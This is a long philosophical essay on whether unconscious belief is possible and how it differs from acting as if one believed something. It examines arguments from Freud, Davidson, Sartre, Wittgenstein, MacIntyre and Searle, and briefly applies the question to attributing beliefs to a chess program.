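# Unconscious belief, acting as if one believed, and the attribution of beliefs to AI systems

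## Belief, dispositions and the question about unconscious belief

An unconscious belief is a belief that its holder is not aware of and may sincerely deny. Sigmund Freud, the founder of psychoanalysis, used unconscious mental states to explain slips of the tongue, dreams and neurotic symptoms. Philosophers have since argued about whether the idea makes sense and what it is to have such a belief. In *Problems of Rationality*, the American philosopher Donald Davidson (2004) gives the example of a man who "forgets" that today is Thursday because he does not want to keep a disagreeable social engagement.

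Davidson describes this man in one sentence, and the case needs more detail before it raises a question. Suppose the engagement is a dinner at seven. In the morning the man walks past the calendar he usually checks. He lets a call from his host go unanswered. At half past five he volunteers for a job that will keep him at the office until nine. When a colleague asks him what day it is, he sincerely answers that it is Wednesday.

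Apart from that answer, he has behaved like someone who believes that today is Thursday and wants to miss the dinner. He may unconsciously believe that it is Thursday. Or something in him may make him act as if he believed it, in which case we need not attribute the belief to him. It is not obvious how different these explanations are, since anyone who tries to spell out what "acting as if he believed it" involves may end up attributing the belief after all.

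If the man had just lost track of the week, there might be no belief left to attribute to him, because his reluctance might have removed it altogether. Wakefield (2018), in *"Unconscious" as "Mental and Not Conscious"*, makes this point about repression, Freud's term for the active exclusion of an idea from consciousness. The term leaves open the possibility that repression simply destroys the idea. The man's steering, the unanswered call and the late job suggest that he still has the belief about what day it is.

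### Belief as a state, and dispositions

Belief is the standard example of a propositional attitude, a mental state directed at a proposition. A proposition is roughly what a sentence expresses, so "snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the general form as "S A that P", where S is the person, A is the attitude and P is a sentence. One person can believe that today is Thursday while another doubts it and a third dreads it, and all three attitudes are directed at the same proposition.

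In this usage, a person can believe something without thinking about it. *The Limits of the Doxastic* (Crane and Farkas, 2022) distinguishes two things called belief. One is a standing state, such as the belief that 2 + 2 = 4, which most people have held since elementary school and hardly ever think about. The other is an occurrent thought or judgement, the event of consciously taking something to be true, which may last only a moment. In *The Unity of Unconsciousness*, Crane (2017) reserves the word "belief" for the standing state, because a belief lasts through sleep and an event of thinking does not. On that usage every belief is unconscious, so the puzzle about the man cannot just be that he has a belief he is not currently thinking about.

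Many philosophers explain standing belief in terms of dispositions. A disposition is a tendency to do certain things in certain conditions, and a thing can have one without currently showing it. Salt in a dry cupboard, for example, is still soluble. Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, expresses a disposition as a conditional: if condition C holds, object O will enter, or is likely to enter, state S. The onset of C is the trigger (the salt goes into water), and O's entering S is the manifestation (the salt dissolves).

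A belief goes with a cluster of dispositions. Schwitzgebel's example is the belief that there is beer in the fridge. Someone who has it will tend to say so when the subject comes up, go to the fridge when she wants a beer, and offer one to a thirsty guest. She will also have private tendencies, such as being surprised if the shelf is empty and perhaps saying to herself that there is beer. And she will tend to draw conclusions from the belief, such as that there is beer in the house. All these dispositions hold only other things being equal. A host who keeps quiet about the beer because he is stingy still believes it is there.

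The man in the office has an odd mix of the dispositions that go with believing that today is Thursday. He avoids the calendar and the telephone, but he does not tell himself that it is Thursday, and he will be surprised, or at least feel surprised, when his host complains the next morning. Unlike the stingy host's, his missing dispositions can't be explained by concealment, because he tries to answer his colleague truthfully and says "Wednesday."

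### Reason explanation

Talk of dispositions leaves out that beliefs ordinarily make sense of what people do. Davidson illustrates this with a story from Freud. A man walking in a park stumbles on a branch, thinks it may endanger others and throws it into a hedge. On the way home it occurs to him that the branch may be sticking out of the hedge, so he gets off his tram, goes back and returns the branch to the path. Everything here except the stumble has a reason explanation, which explains an action or attitude by beliefs and desires that both cause it and make it reasonable from the agent's point of view.

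Davidson sets two conditions on such explanations. The contents of the belief and the desire must fit the act, so that anyone who had them could see something worthwhile in it: he wanted to remove a danger and believed that the branch was one. They must also be the reasons on which he acted, which means that they played a part in causing the act. It is easy to meet one condition without the other. The man in the office may have an overdue report, which would be a perfectly good reason to stay late, and still not be staying because of it. (Davidson adds that the two conditions together are not quite enough, since some ways in which a belief and a desire can cause an act do not yield a reason explanation.)

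A reason explanation of the late job would be that he wants to miss the dinner and believes it is tonight. Without the belief, the want explains very little, because a man who thinks the dinner is tomorrow has no need to stay late today. Anyone who wants to explain his evening by his reasons therefore has a motive for crediting him with the belief he denies. The alternative is to explain the evening in some other way, perhaps by causes that are not reasons, as one explains a blush.

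### Out of mind, and out of reach

An avowal is a sincere first-person statement of what one believes, wants or intends, and people can normally make one without studying themselves. Suppose the man's wife lays out the evidence about the calendar, the call and the job, and he concludes, "I must have known it was Thursday." He has now attributed the belief to himself, but he inferred it from his conduct, as she did, and he could have reached the same conclusion about a stranger. The philosopher Richard Moran makes the general point that believing one has a certain belief is not enough to make an unconscious belief conscious.

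D. H. Finkelstein has proposed that a belief is conscious if its holder can express it simply by ascribing it to himself. A reply, *Finkelstein on the difference between conscious and unconscious belief* (2004), instead counts a belief as conscious if the person has ascribed it to himself without relying on evidence about his behaviour, and as unconscious otherwise. Taken literally, this makes a belief unconscious whenever its holder has never ascribed it to himself, which must be true of most of what anybody believes. The ability to avow a belief seems the better test for the man in the office, because he, unlike other people, can't avow that today is Thursday as soon as someone asks.

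Freud (1912) drew a similar line in *A Note on the Unconscious in Psycho-Analysis*. An idea can leave consciousness and later return from memory unchanged, and in between it is latent. Such an idea is "unconscious" in what Freud calls the descriptive sense, meaning only that it is in the mind and the person is not aware of it. If it comes back without difficulty, he calls it "foreconscious" (now usually "preconscious").

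Freud then describes an experiment by the French physician Hippolyte Bernheim, who hypnotises someone and orders him to perform a certain act at a fixed time after waking, such as half an hour. The person wakes with no memory of the hypnosis. At the appointed time he suddenly feels an impulse to perform the act, and he does so consciously but without knowing why. He is conscious of the idea of the act but not of the order that causes him to perform it, so Freud calls the order "active and unconscious at the same time".

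Freud draws on this and on his patients to arrive at the dynamic sense of "unconscious", which applies to ideas that stay out of consciousness however strong and active they are. He thought that in the neuroses something actively keeps these ideas out, and that the analyst encounters it as the patient's resistance when an idea comes close to consciousness.

Everything that is unconscious in the dynamic sense is also unconscious in the descriptive sense, as Wakefield points out, but the reverse does not hold. A belief that is merely out of mind, like the one about 2 + 2, is unconscious only in the descriptive sense. A belief that shapes what a person does but that he cannot avow even when asked matches the dynamic sense. The match is a little loose, because Freud used "dynamic" sometimes for active ideas and sometimes for repressed ones, and Wakefield shows that the two do not always coincide.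 By 1923 Freud had accepted that some mental activity, including the mind's defences, is inaccessible to consciousness without being repressed. The man's reluctance makes repression a natural guess in his case, but one can hold that he is unable to avow the belief and have no theory of why.

Freud writes mostly of unconscious ideas, and a person can have an idea without believing it. One of his examples is a hysterical patient who vomits "from the idea of being pregnant". This phrase does not settle whether she believes that she is pregnant.

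### Three readings

Suppose everyone agrees that the man cannot avow that today is Thursday, and that something about Thursday is shaping his evening. The sentence "he unconsciously believes that today is Thursday" might still mean any of these:

- He has an ordinary belief that today is Thursday, and all he lacks is awareness of it.
- He has some other mental state, which resembles a belief in part of what it does.
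- Something in him causes him to act as if he believed that today is Thursday, and the sentence claims no more than that. This is the as-if reading.

Davidson's words fit the ordinary-belief reading. He describes unconscious states as like conscious beliefs, desires and emotions "aside from awareness", and he thinks observers may posit them to explain otherwise unexplained behaviour. Crane reports that contemporary philosophers of mind usually take a similar view of content, holding that what a person believes is a proposition whether or not the belief is conscious.

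If a man has an ordinary belief that today is Thursday, it should do more than keep him away from one dinner. It should lead to other beliefs, such as that tomorrow is Friday, and help him satisfy desires that have nothing to do with his host. Suppose he has parked in a street that closes for cleaning on Thursday evenings. Moving the car would be evidence of an ordinary belief. If he left it there, that would suggest something narrower than an ordinary belief, though not conclusively, since whatever keeps the belief from his awareness might also prevent some of its usual effects.

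Several proposed states resemble belief without being belief. The best known is the philosopher Tamar Gendler's "alief", an automatic state that, unlike a belief, does not respond to evidence. Crane's proposal is harder to classify. He reads Freud as treating the unconscious as wholly different in nature from consciousness, and he agrees with at least that much. In Crane's view, a person has one large body of dispositions toward the world, often vaguer and more confused than any sentence about it. Attributing a belief picks out an aspect of that whole, much as a scientific model simplifies the thing it models. Crane counts many such attributions as literally true. He could accept that the man believes today is Thursday while denying that there must be a separate item in him with exactly that content.

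Crane and Farkas go further and question whether the unconscious mind divides into beliefs and desires at all. They suspect that in many cases where people's actions don't match what they say they believe, tastes and feelings explain the behavior that other philosophers attribute to a hidden belief. Perhaps the man dreads the calendar and the telephone themselves, and his dread involves no belief about what day it is.

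The as-if reading leaves open what causes the behaviour, which could be that dread, a habit, or a brain state with no psychological description. Freud discussed a related view, that a latent idea is only a physical disposition for the conscious idea to recur. He replied that this begs the question by assuming that "mental" and "conscious" mean the same. The philosopher John Searle holds a modern version, summarised by Eagle (2013), in which what remains without consciousness is a brain state that can cause conscious ones. However, these are dispositions to produce conscious thoughts, while the as-if reading concerns whatever produces the behaviour. Something evidently steers the man past the calendar, whether or not it could ever surface as the thought that today is Thursday.

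According to the traditional dispositional theory of belief, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, to believe something is to be disposed overall to act as though it is the case. Philosophers who reject the theory treat that disposition only as good evidence of belief. Whether the as-if reading differs from attributing a belief depends partly on who is right about this, and partly on how much of a believer's usual conduct "acting as if" has to include.

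This choice also arises for AI systems. The same encyclopedia entry describes a chess program that almost always tries to get its queen out early, although nothing in its code represents that aim. One can say that the program believes it should get its queen out early, that it has some lesser state that plays part of the role of a belief, or only that its design causes it to play as if it had this belief. Its moves fit all three descriptions.

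## Arguments that unconscious belief is impossible

On two of the three readings, the man in the office has a mental state he isn't aware of. Several philosophers have argued that no such state can exist, or that talk of one adds nothing to a description of what he does. If they are right, "he unconsciously believes that today is Thursday" can mean little more than it does on the as-if reading.

### Is the mental conscious by definition?

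The shortest argument starts from the premise that "mental" means conscious. If so, "unconscious belief" is a contradiction, because a belief is a mental state, and no observation of patients or hypnotised people could show that such beliefs exist. In a 1923 passage that Wakefield quotes, Freud complained that most people with a philosophical education found the idea of an unconscious mental state absurd and thought that logic alone could refute it.

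The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre considers two variants of the argument in *The Unconscious* (2004, first published in 1958). In one, words like "wish", "fear" and "motive" refer to features of conscious life, so unconscious wishes would be "unconscious conscious states". MacIntyre replies that these words also describe patterns of conduct, which other people can observe and the person acting may not notice. Novelists relied on this long before Freud. In Thomas Love Peacock's *Gryll Grange*, Lord Curryfin thinks he is still courting one woman while he falls "unconsciously and inextricably" into the pursuit of another, and readers easily understand what is happening.

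The other version of the argument is that nobody can know anything about a belief they are unaware of, so nobody can say that such a belief exists. But other people may be aware of it. For example, the wife of the man in the office may notice that he is avoiding the dinner even though he doesn't.

Freud objected that defining the mental as conscious begs the question, but his opponents could say the same of a wider definition that includes unconscious states. He needed some reason to prefer the wider definition, and he gave two in his 1915 essay "The Unconscious".

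One reason is that conscious life has gaps. Ideas occur to people without their knowing where they came from, and people reach conclusions without knowing how. These conscious events are disconnected on their own, but they form an intelligible sequence if we add unconscious mental acts between them. Wakefield calls this the continuity argument and points out that it needs no premise about repression or illness. Similarly, the man's unanswered call and late job have no evident connection until we add the belief that today is Thursday.

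In most such cases we can only guess what fills the gap. Bernheim's experiment with post-hypnotic suggestion is better evidence, because the hypnotist knows what he ordered. The philosopher Cord Friebe counts what the person then does as an action, unlike a knee jerk, for which nobody would look for a reason.

There are good objections to the continuity argument. MacIntyre cites the psychologist William James, who discussed cases in which a forgotten name returns, or a solution comes to mind, after one has stopped looking for it. Perhaps that is how conscious events happen, and they seem to need a hidden link only if we had some right to expect a smoother sequence. If we want a background that influences consciousness, we already have one in the brain. Franz Brentano, who taught Freud philosophy, suggested a third possibility, that geniuses who can't say how they made their discoveries may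 have gone through the steps consciously and forgotten them.

Freud objected in 1912 that the appeal to the brain goes far beyond psychology and denies psychologists the right to explain even memory by their own means. This is more a plea for a research programme than a proof. The argument is stronger when what happens on either side of the gap fits a particular content. A brain process could make a man stay late at work, but the man in the office also avoids the calendar and the telephone, both of which could remind him of tonight's dinner. A physical cause may well explain all of this, but we would still want to know why it produced exactly the conduct that suits someone who believes it is Thursday.

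Freud's other reason is that we don't observe other people's beliefs but infer them from what they say and do, by analogy with ourselves. He proposed that we apply the same method to our own acts: if I can't connect something I did with the rest of my conscious life, I should judge it as I would if someone else had done it. The man would be following this advice if he accepted his wife's evidence and concluded that he must have known.

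This proposal has me treat my own unexplained acts as if they were another person's. But the mind we infer in another person is conscious, so it seems that I should infer a second consciousness in myself. Freud refused to do so, because he thought a consciousness that its own possessor is unaware of was even more objectionable than an unconscious idea. Others cited a famous patient of the French physician Eugène Azam as a case of split consciousness, but Freud preferred to say that a single consciousness shifted back and forth between two groups of ideas.

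The two cases also differ in a way that favours Freud's critics. When I infer that a colleague believes it is Thursday, I can usually check by asking her. The man's wife can ask him too, but he says that it is Wednesday. She has the usual kind of evidence for his belief, but his answer does not confirm it.

### Sartre's censor

Jean-Paul Sartre, in *Being and Nothingness*, which he published in 1943, attacked the idea that a person could stand to part of his own mind as he stands to someone else. On Freud's account, he says, I learn of my hidden drives as hypotheses, much as a scientist learns of atoms, and it becomes possible for me to be deceived without deceiving myself. Sartre calls this "a lie without a liar". He thinks that the liar is still there, in what Freud called the censor, which keeps unacceptable impulses out of consciousness. His argument runs roughly like this:

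1. Repression is selective. Hunger, thirst and acceptable sexual impulses get through to consciousness, and other impulses do not.
2. To select in this way, the censor must know what it is repressing, and must recognise it as something to repress.
3. "All knowing is consciousness of knowing."
4. So the censor is conscious of the impulse, and it has this consciousness precisely in order not to be conscious of the impulse.

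Sartre supports the second premise with Freud's reports of resistance. As the analyst gets close to the truth, the patient turns defiant, refuses to talk or breaks off the treatment. Sartre asks which part of the patient is resisting. He rules out the conscious self, which knows no more about the repressed material than the analyst does and usually chose the treatment. He also rules out the repressed impulse, since it pushes toward consciousness. That leaves the censor, which must then understand where the analyst's questions are leading. Sartre concludes that Freud has only moved self-deception, which Sartre calls "bad faith", from the whole person to a part.

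The second premise has some plausibility, because whatever keeps the man away from every reminder of the dinner must be sensitive to what counts as a reminder, and reminders can be as different as a calendar and a telephone call. But a process can be sensitive to something without anyone being conscious of it. A vending machine rejects foreign coins and is aware of nothing. Sartre answers that the censor chooses, and that whoever chooses must be aware of choosing. A Freudian can deny that anything in the man chooses in that sense, or can accept that something does and reject the third premise. Sartre takes that premise, in a stronger form, from the French philosopher Alain, and supports it with little more than the question of how there could be "a knowledge which is ignorant of itself".

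Sartre has a weak kind of consciousness in mind. His example elsewhere in the book is of someone counting cigarettes, absorbed in them and not thinking about himself. When asked what he is doing, he replies at once that he is counting, which Sartre takes to show that he was conscious of counting all along. But the man in the office, when asked what day it is, sincerely gives the wrong answer. If a ready and correct answer is the evidence for this weak consciousness, that evidence is missing in exactly the cases Freud cared about.

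Awareness might also be present at first and then disappear. Wakefield describes a proposal by James Mill, the nineteenth-century philosopher, that people avoid certain thoughts until the avoidance becomes a habit and they can no longer bring those thoughts to mind. Someone who has spent years not looking at unwelcome dates may no longer need a censor to keep them out of mind.

Sartre's argument is stronger when applied to some cases from the Viennese psychiatrist Wilhelm Stekel. Stekel's patients denied feeling sexual pleasure, although their husbands reported signs of it. They eventually admitted that during sex they deliberately thought about other things, such as the household accounts. They had to notice the pleasure to turn away from it on purpose, so their denials were not evidence of anything unconscious. Some of what is taken for unconscious belief may be like this, but it doesn't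 follow that all of it is. The man in the office, for example, has made no such admission.

### Unconscious toothache

In notes he dictated to his Cambridge students in 1933–34, Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what people have found out when they announce that there are unconscious mental states. He didn't argue that such states are impossible.

Suppose, Wittgenstein says, that people find it practical to call a certain kind of painless tooth decay "unconscious toothache". They can then say that a man has toothache but doesn't know it. There is nothing wrong with this new notation, because anyone can translate it back into the old one by saying that the man has a bad tooth that doesn't hurt. Wittgenstein thought that psychoanalysts speak of unconscious thoughts and volitions in just this sense.

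The new expression "unconscious toothache" causes trouble because of the pictures it brings to mind. One person thinks scientists have made a stupendous discovery, a pain that nobody feels. Another asks how such a thing is possible, and when the scientist assures him that it is a proved fact, he is not satisfied but doesn't know what to answer. Wittgenstein advises looking at how people use the words in this case, and in particular asking what they would call "getting to know" about the toothache. People get to know about an unconscious toothache by having a dentist look at the tooth, whereas an ordinary toothache involves little or no process of getting to know.

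Wittgenstein treats fear similarly. Someone feels a vague dread and later says, "Now I know what I was afraid of." Wittgenstein allows us to say either that the dread had an object all along and the person didn't know it, or that it had no object, as crying has none, and the person has since connected it with something.

On this view, "he unconsciously believes that today is Thursday" is a statement about what the man does and what he can't tell us. This is close to the as-if reading but claims even less, since on the as-if reading something in him causes the conduct. The comparison with teeth is strained in one respect. We can describe the decay fully without the word "toothache", so it is clear what the new phrase relabels, but nobody has an independent description of whatever causes the man's conduct.

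A mere notation also gives nobody a reason to expect anything new. Suppose his wife decides that he believes it is Thursday and so predicts that he will move his car before the street cleaning, which he does. She has used the attribution to learn something that wasn't in her description of his behaviour. If attributions of unconscious belief regularly led to successful predictions like this, it would be hard to regard them as shorthand for conduct already observed.

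### Describing without a hidden cause

MacIntyre applies this sort of doubt to Freud in detail. He accepts the adjective "unconscious" and the adverb "unconsciously" as descriptions of what people do, but rejects the noun "the unconscious" as the name of something that explains what they do.

One of his cases is Freud's patient of nineteen who couldn't go to bed without a ritual. She had to remove jugs, clocks and anything else that might fall or make a noise, then inspect the room, then put the light on and inspect it again. Before Freud, people would have said that her strange behaviour had the effect of keeping her awake. Freud said that she did it in order not to sleep. MacIntyre thinks that this is a real discovery, but a discovery about what she was doing. Freud's further story, about what had happened to her as a child, is logically independent of it. (MacIntyre also accuses Freud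 of confusing purposes with causes, a charge that bears on Davidson's defence.)

MacIntyre objects to the noun "the unconscious" on either of two readings. If it names a realm that really exists but that nobody can observe, we can have no evidence for it. If it names a theoretical entity, like the electron or the gene, we are justified in positing it only if it yields predictions that we couldn't make without it, and MacIntyre finds none. People who have never heard of the unconscious can test Freud's claims that certain childhood experiences lead to certain adult traits and that recalling the past changes behaviour. Repression was supposed to explain these connections, but we can't observe it happening, because an idea that we noticed ourselves repressing would not be repressed. If we use "repression" only for what we do observe, such as a man who can't recall something and whose anxiety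 vanishes when he does, the word restates the facts it was meant to explain.

MacIntyre illustrates the difference between describing and explaining with a model by Konrad Lorenz, who studied animal behaviour. Lorenz pictured an animal's drive as water in a reservoir. Repeated responses drain the reservoir, and the responses weaken. After a long wait it overflows, and the animal performs the response without any stimulus. MacIntyre says it would be silly to ask for evidence of the water, because the model says only that the animal behaves "as if" it had a reservoir, not "because" it has one. Freud, however, meant the unconscious to explain behaviour.

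MacIntyre's view of what "unconscious" describes goes beyond behaviour, so it doesn't straightforwardly support the as-if reading. It makes no sense to say that salt that dissolves only seems to be soluble, but Smith can behave ambitiously without being ambitious, so we also have to ask him. If he avows the ambition, that settles the question. If he denies it but has no other plausible explanation of his conduct, we may call his ambition unconscious. MacIntyre concludes that when we ascribe an intention to someone, we are saying something about what he does and also about what he would avow under certain conditions, which for a neurotic may include years of analysis.

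MacIntyre does not explicitly extend this from intentions to beliefs. If we do, the man unconsciously believes that it is Thursday only if he would avow it once whatever is stopping him were gone. The as-if reading does not require this. A habit or a dread of telephones could keep leading him to avoid the dinner even if there were no circumstances in which he would say, "Yes, I knew it was Thursday."

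MacIntyre later gave up part of his case. In the preface to the 2004 edition he says that in the 1950s he was too influenced by positivist ideas about what can be observed and verified, and he concedes that the philosopher Donald Levy was right to criticise his treatment of repression. He now explains the young woman's ritual as the effect of an unconscious desire, and adds that another unconscious desire kept her from recognising this. His complaint that the noun "the unconscious" yields no new predictions does not depend on positivism and could still hold, but it is a stronger objection to a hidden realm than to particular unconscious desires and beliefs.

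### Searle's connection principle

John Searle gave the link with consciousness an argument of its own in 1992. It begins with the fact that people think of things in one way rather than another, which Searle calls the "aspectual shape" of a mental state. A thirsty man can want water without wanting H₂O, if he has never heard of hydrogen. The steps are roughly these:

1. Every genuine belief or desire has an aspectual shape.
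2. Facts about behaviour or about neurons do not settle what that shape is. The thirsty man reaches for the same glass either way.
3. While a state is unconscious, the only facts about it are facts about neurons.
4. So an unconscious state can have an aspectual shape only by being the sort of state that could become conscious, where the shape would show itself.

Searle concludes that a state is mental only if it is at least potentially conscious, which he calls the connection principle. On this view, while a state is unconscious, it exists only as the brain's capacity to cause conscious states. In Crane's summary, there is only conscious intentionality (the capacity of thoughts to be about things) and its neural basis. Searle compares calling an unconscious state mental to calling a chemical in a bottle a poison, since both describe something by what it can do. He holds that brain processes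 that could never become conscious are not mental, even if it is useful to talk as though they were. He classes such talk with saying that a lawn is thirsty, and calls what it attributes "as-if intentionality".

Searle can accept that the man believes today is Thursday, because "could become conscious" means could in principle, even if repression or an injury prevents it in practice. While the block lasts, the belief consists of a brain state and what that state can cause. For the man to be merely acting as if he believed it, the cause of his conduct would have to be something that could never, even in principle, become a conscious thought about what day it is.

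Crane rejects the view because psychology and cognitive science refer to unconscious mental processes without difficulty. This does little to refute Searle, who claims that much of this talk is as-if talk, however successful the science is.

David Livingstone Smith (1999) defends Freud in *Donald Davidson*, a chapter of his book on Freud's philosophy. He regards Searle's position as a sophisticated revival of the physical-disposition view that Freud rejected, a version of which John Stuart Mill had held. He concludes that Freud's criticisms still apply to the revived version.

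Searle argues for the connection, so the charge of begging the question doesn't work well against him. The hypnotist's order is a harder problem for him, because it takes effect while it is unconscious and the effect fits its content. A capacity to cause the conscious thought "I was told to do this" doesn't explain the act, because the person has no such thought at the time. Searle can answer that the same brain state causes the act and can cause the thought. But then a state whose only aspectual shape comes from what it could cause in consciousness is producing conduct that fits one content rather than another. Someone impressed by that fit will question his second premise and hold that enough conduct, in enough different circumstances, can settle what a person believes.

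### What each argument assumes about awareness

The argument from definition requires the strongest premise, that people have a belief only while they are aware of it. This premise is hard to accept because it implies that people stop believing that 2 + 2 = 4 whenever they think about something else, and keep only a disposition to think it again.

Sartre's premise is that nobody can know something and act on it without being conscious of knowing it. To get from this claim about knowledge to a conclusion about unconscious belief, he must add that whatever keeps a belief out of awareness does so by knowing what the belief is. His argument therefore doesn't apply to beliefs that people are unaware of for some other reason.

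Wittgenstein's remark assumes that we ordinarily call something a thought or a wish partly on the basis of the person's own awareness of it, so dropping that condition changes how we use the word. MacIntyre requires only that the person could avow the state under some conditions, perhaps remote ones, and Searle requires only that the state be of a kind that could become conscious. Both weaker premises allow that the man believes, all evening, that today is Thursday, but they exclude a belief that he could not avow or consciously think under any conditions.

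## Davidson's defence of Freud

Davidson's essay "Paradoxes of Irrationality" (1982), which grew out of a 1978 lecture to British psychoanalysts, is almost entirely about how people can be irrational, whether by acting against their own judgement or by believing something because they would like it to be true. He argues that anyone who wants to explain this has to accept some of Freud's most general ideas. He discusses the unconscious only at the end, in about a page, and thinks that by then he has dealt with the main difficulties.

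### Three doctrines and two objections

Davidson finds three doctrines at every stage of Freud's mature work:

1. The mind contains several partly independent structures, which have thoughts, desires and memories.
2. These structures are in some ways like people. The beliefs and wants in one of them can combine, as they do when a person acts intentionally, to cause further events in the mind or outside it.
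3. When something in one structure affects another structure, we must sometimes think of it on the model of a physical force.

All this is much weaker than Freud's own theory, and someone could accept it while rejecting nearly everything Freud said about childhood. Davidson says he is defending ideas at the conceptual end of Freud's thought, not the empirical end. He wants to show that these ideas make sense and that we need them, whether or not Freud had good evidence about his patients.

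Many philosophers have found the idea of a divided mind unintelligible. Beliefs, desires and actions belong to people. If we assign them to parts of a person, each part seems to become a little person who fights the others, deceives them and keeps secrets from them. Sartre suggested that there would also be no point in holding people responsible, since a person's acts would really be the acts of something less than the person.

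Another objection is that Freud mixed reasons with causes. He found motives for slips of the tongue and exaggerated fears, which nobody had explained by reasons before. But he also described the mind in terms taken from hydraulics and mechanics. MacIntyre and others thought that he was trying to bring under causal laws what only reasons can explain. Davidson answers the general charge by arguing that a reason explanation is already causal, because the belief and the desire must have helped to cause the act. He still has to account for cases where a belief or desire causes something without being a reason for it.

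### Going back for the branch

Davidson adds a detail to the story of the man who got off his tram to take a branch out of a hedge and put it back on the path. Suppose the man wants to protect other walkers but judges that saving himself time and trouble matters more. He goes back anyway. Philosophers call this weakness of will, or akrasia.

Having reasons on both sides is not irrational. Someone who has promised to be in Addis Ababa and in Bora Bora on the same day has good reasons for two incompatible journeys, and he doesn't contradict himself by recognising both. On Davidson's view, the man's decision to go back doesn't contradict his judgement that, in the light of all his reasons, he should stay on the tram, because the judgement is conditional on those reasons and the decision is unconditional. He is inconsistent only because he also holds that he ought to act on his own best judgement.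 Davidson later calls this the principle of continence, and thinks that nobody could have intentions without mostly conforming to it.

One extreme view, which Davidson calls the Plato Principle, is that no intentional action can be internally irrational, so such cases never happen. On this view, people do what they think best, and only ignorance explains their foolish or evil acts. The opposite extreme, the Medea Principle, is that people can act against their better judgement, but only when an alien force overwhelms the will. Medea begs her own hand not to murder her children, as if the hand were someone else's. If the man were like her, we could blame him only for not resisting hard enough.

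Neither principle fits a man who knows he has a better option and goes back on purpose to remove a danger. Aristotle thought that a weak-willed agent stops being actively aware of part of what he knows, but this man is clearly aware of the time and trouble that going back will take.

According to Davidson, the man's desire to move the branch enters into his decision twice. First he weighs it against other considerations, which outweigh it. Then it causes him to ignore his principle of acting on the result of this weighing. The desire is a good reason for moving the branch, and it even gives him a motive for ignoring the principle, since otherwise the branch stays where it is. But it is not a reason against the principle, which he still holds, so in this second role it is only a cause.

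Wishful thinking is simpler. A young man wishes he had well-shaped calves, and the wish makes him believe he does. The belief gives him pleasure, so he has a reason to want it, but his wish is not evidence that it is true. If the wish alone explains the belief, the belief is irrational. He may know all this about himself, so wishful thinking need not involve anything unconscious.

### The dilemma about the cause

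In both examples one mental state causes another without being a reason for it. Davidson thinks this is common in irrationality, but he sees a difficulty in describing the cause.

Davidson holds that every mental event is also a physical event, so we can describe the cause as a brain event, or simply as a force that acts on the mind. That explanation may be true, but it leaves out the irrationality, because only things with content can fit together or fail to fit, and a mere force has no content. Davidson calls such blind forces non-rational, not irrational. For example, if a passing bird causes someone to believe that an aeroplane is passing, the belief is false, but the bird is not a reason for it, good or bad.

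We can instead describe the cause as a mental state with a content, such as the wish for well-shaped calves. Now it could be a reason. But the only clear pattern we have for explaining one mental state by another, Davidson says, requires that the cause actually be a reason for the effect. If it is one, the effect is not irrational after all. So a blind force explains no irrationality, and a mental cause seems to explain it only by turning it into something reasonable. (The as-if reading, which specifies the cause of the conduct only as "something in him", has to face this dilemma too.)

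### Two minds, and one divided mind

Davidson's solution begins with a case involving two people. I want you to come into my garden, so I grow a beautiful flower there. You see it from outside, long for a closer look and come in. My wish caused your longing and your action, but it was not a reason for either, and you may not have known about it. Both the cause and the effect are mental, and neither of us has been irrational.

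Davidson suggests that the same thing can happen in one person if the cause and the effect are separate enough. He therefore divides the mind into parts, each of which must be more consistent than the whole, since otherwise the comparison with two people would be pointless. One part of the man on the tram contains his judgement that he should stay on, and another contains his intention to go back, each with the beliefs and desires that support it. The desire to move the branch can then act across the boundary between the parts, as your neighbour's wish acted on you, and cause the man to ignore his principle without giving him a reason to reject it.

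The man has already compared his desire to save time with his desire to protect walkers, so both desires must belong to the part of his mind that compared them. The conflict is therefore not between Reason and Passion. The parts also overlap. For instance, his belief that there is a branch in the hedge presumably belongs to both.

Davidson says that the thoughts and feelings are the person's, and that none of this requires a little agent in each part of the mind. A boundary between parts lies wherever the thoughts and feelings stop being reasons for one another. This is his answer to the complaint that only people can have beliefs and desires. It also shows how little he means by saying that the parts are like people.

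In "Deception and Division" (1986), Davidson applies the idea to self-deception. Carlos has failed his driving test twice, and his instructor has been discouraging. He realises that his evidence points to a third failure, which he finds painful to think about. So he dwells on his charm and on the fact that he knows the examiner, until he believes that he will pass. He has a good motive for acquiring this belief but poor evidence for its truth. To keep it, he has to avoid applying his usual rule that one should believe whatever one's total evidence best supports. Davidson says that this rule is walled off from the rest of his mind. In an extreme case, the belief that he will fail is walled off too, but it still has effects.

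A person can deceive himself more simply with the help of a bad memory. Davidson imagines deliberately writing the wrong date for an unpleasant meeting a year away in his appointment book, and counting on forgetting the trick by then. Once he has forgotten, he just has a false belief that doesn't depend on an opposing one, so he doesn't need a divided mind. Carlos does need one, because only his continuing awareness of the evidence keeps him working to avoid its conclusion.

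The man in the office is more like Carlos. On this picture, he believes that today is Thursday and also believes that it is Wednesday, but never puts the two beliefs together. His belief that it is Thursday, along with his wish to miss the dinner, gives him a reason to volunteer for the late job. The same wish helps cause his belief that it is Wednesday, though the wish is no evidence for that belief.

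Davidson can divide the mind only so far, because he also holds that we can attribute beliefs to people only if we find them largely consistent. He admits that dividing their minds is in tension with this requirement.

### Adding unconscious states

The theory so far doesn't require any mental state to be unconscious. The man on the tram may know exactly what he is doing and why he shouldn't, and Davidson sees no reason why either side of Carlos's divided mind must be closed to consciousness. He uses this to argue for unconscious states. If the theory is coherent when all the states are conscious, he says, it can't become untenable if we suppose that some are sometimes unconscious.

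Davidson adds that the supposition also lets the theory explain more, because we can keep a good explanation of what someone does even if he sincerely denies having the beliefs and desires it relies on. The man in the office seems to need an explanation of this kind, since it is hard to see how he could "forget" that it is Thursday while fully aware of why he was doing so.

The argument is too quick. Adding an assumption to a coherent theory keeps it coherent only if the assumption is itself coherent and consistent with the rest of the theory. For example, a theory of triangles becomes incoherent if we add that some triangles have four sides. Someone who thinks awareness is part of what a belief is will say that adding beliefs without awareness also makes a theory incoherent. Davidson must therefore assume that a belief can remain the same belief when its holder is no longer aware of it.

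His account of belief gives him some grounds for this. In his view, a belief is the belief that it is about to rain because of its relations to events in the world and to other attitudes. For example, it tends to lead someone who wants to stay dry to carry an umbrella. He does not include awareness among the things that make it that belief. But if belief did not require awareness, we would want to know why people can so regularly avow what they believe.

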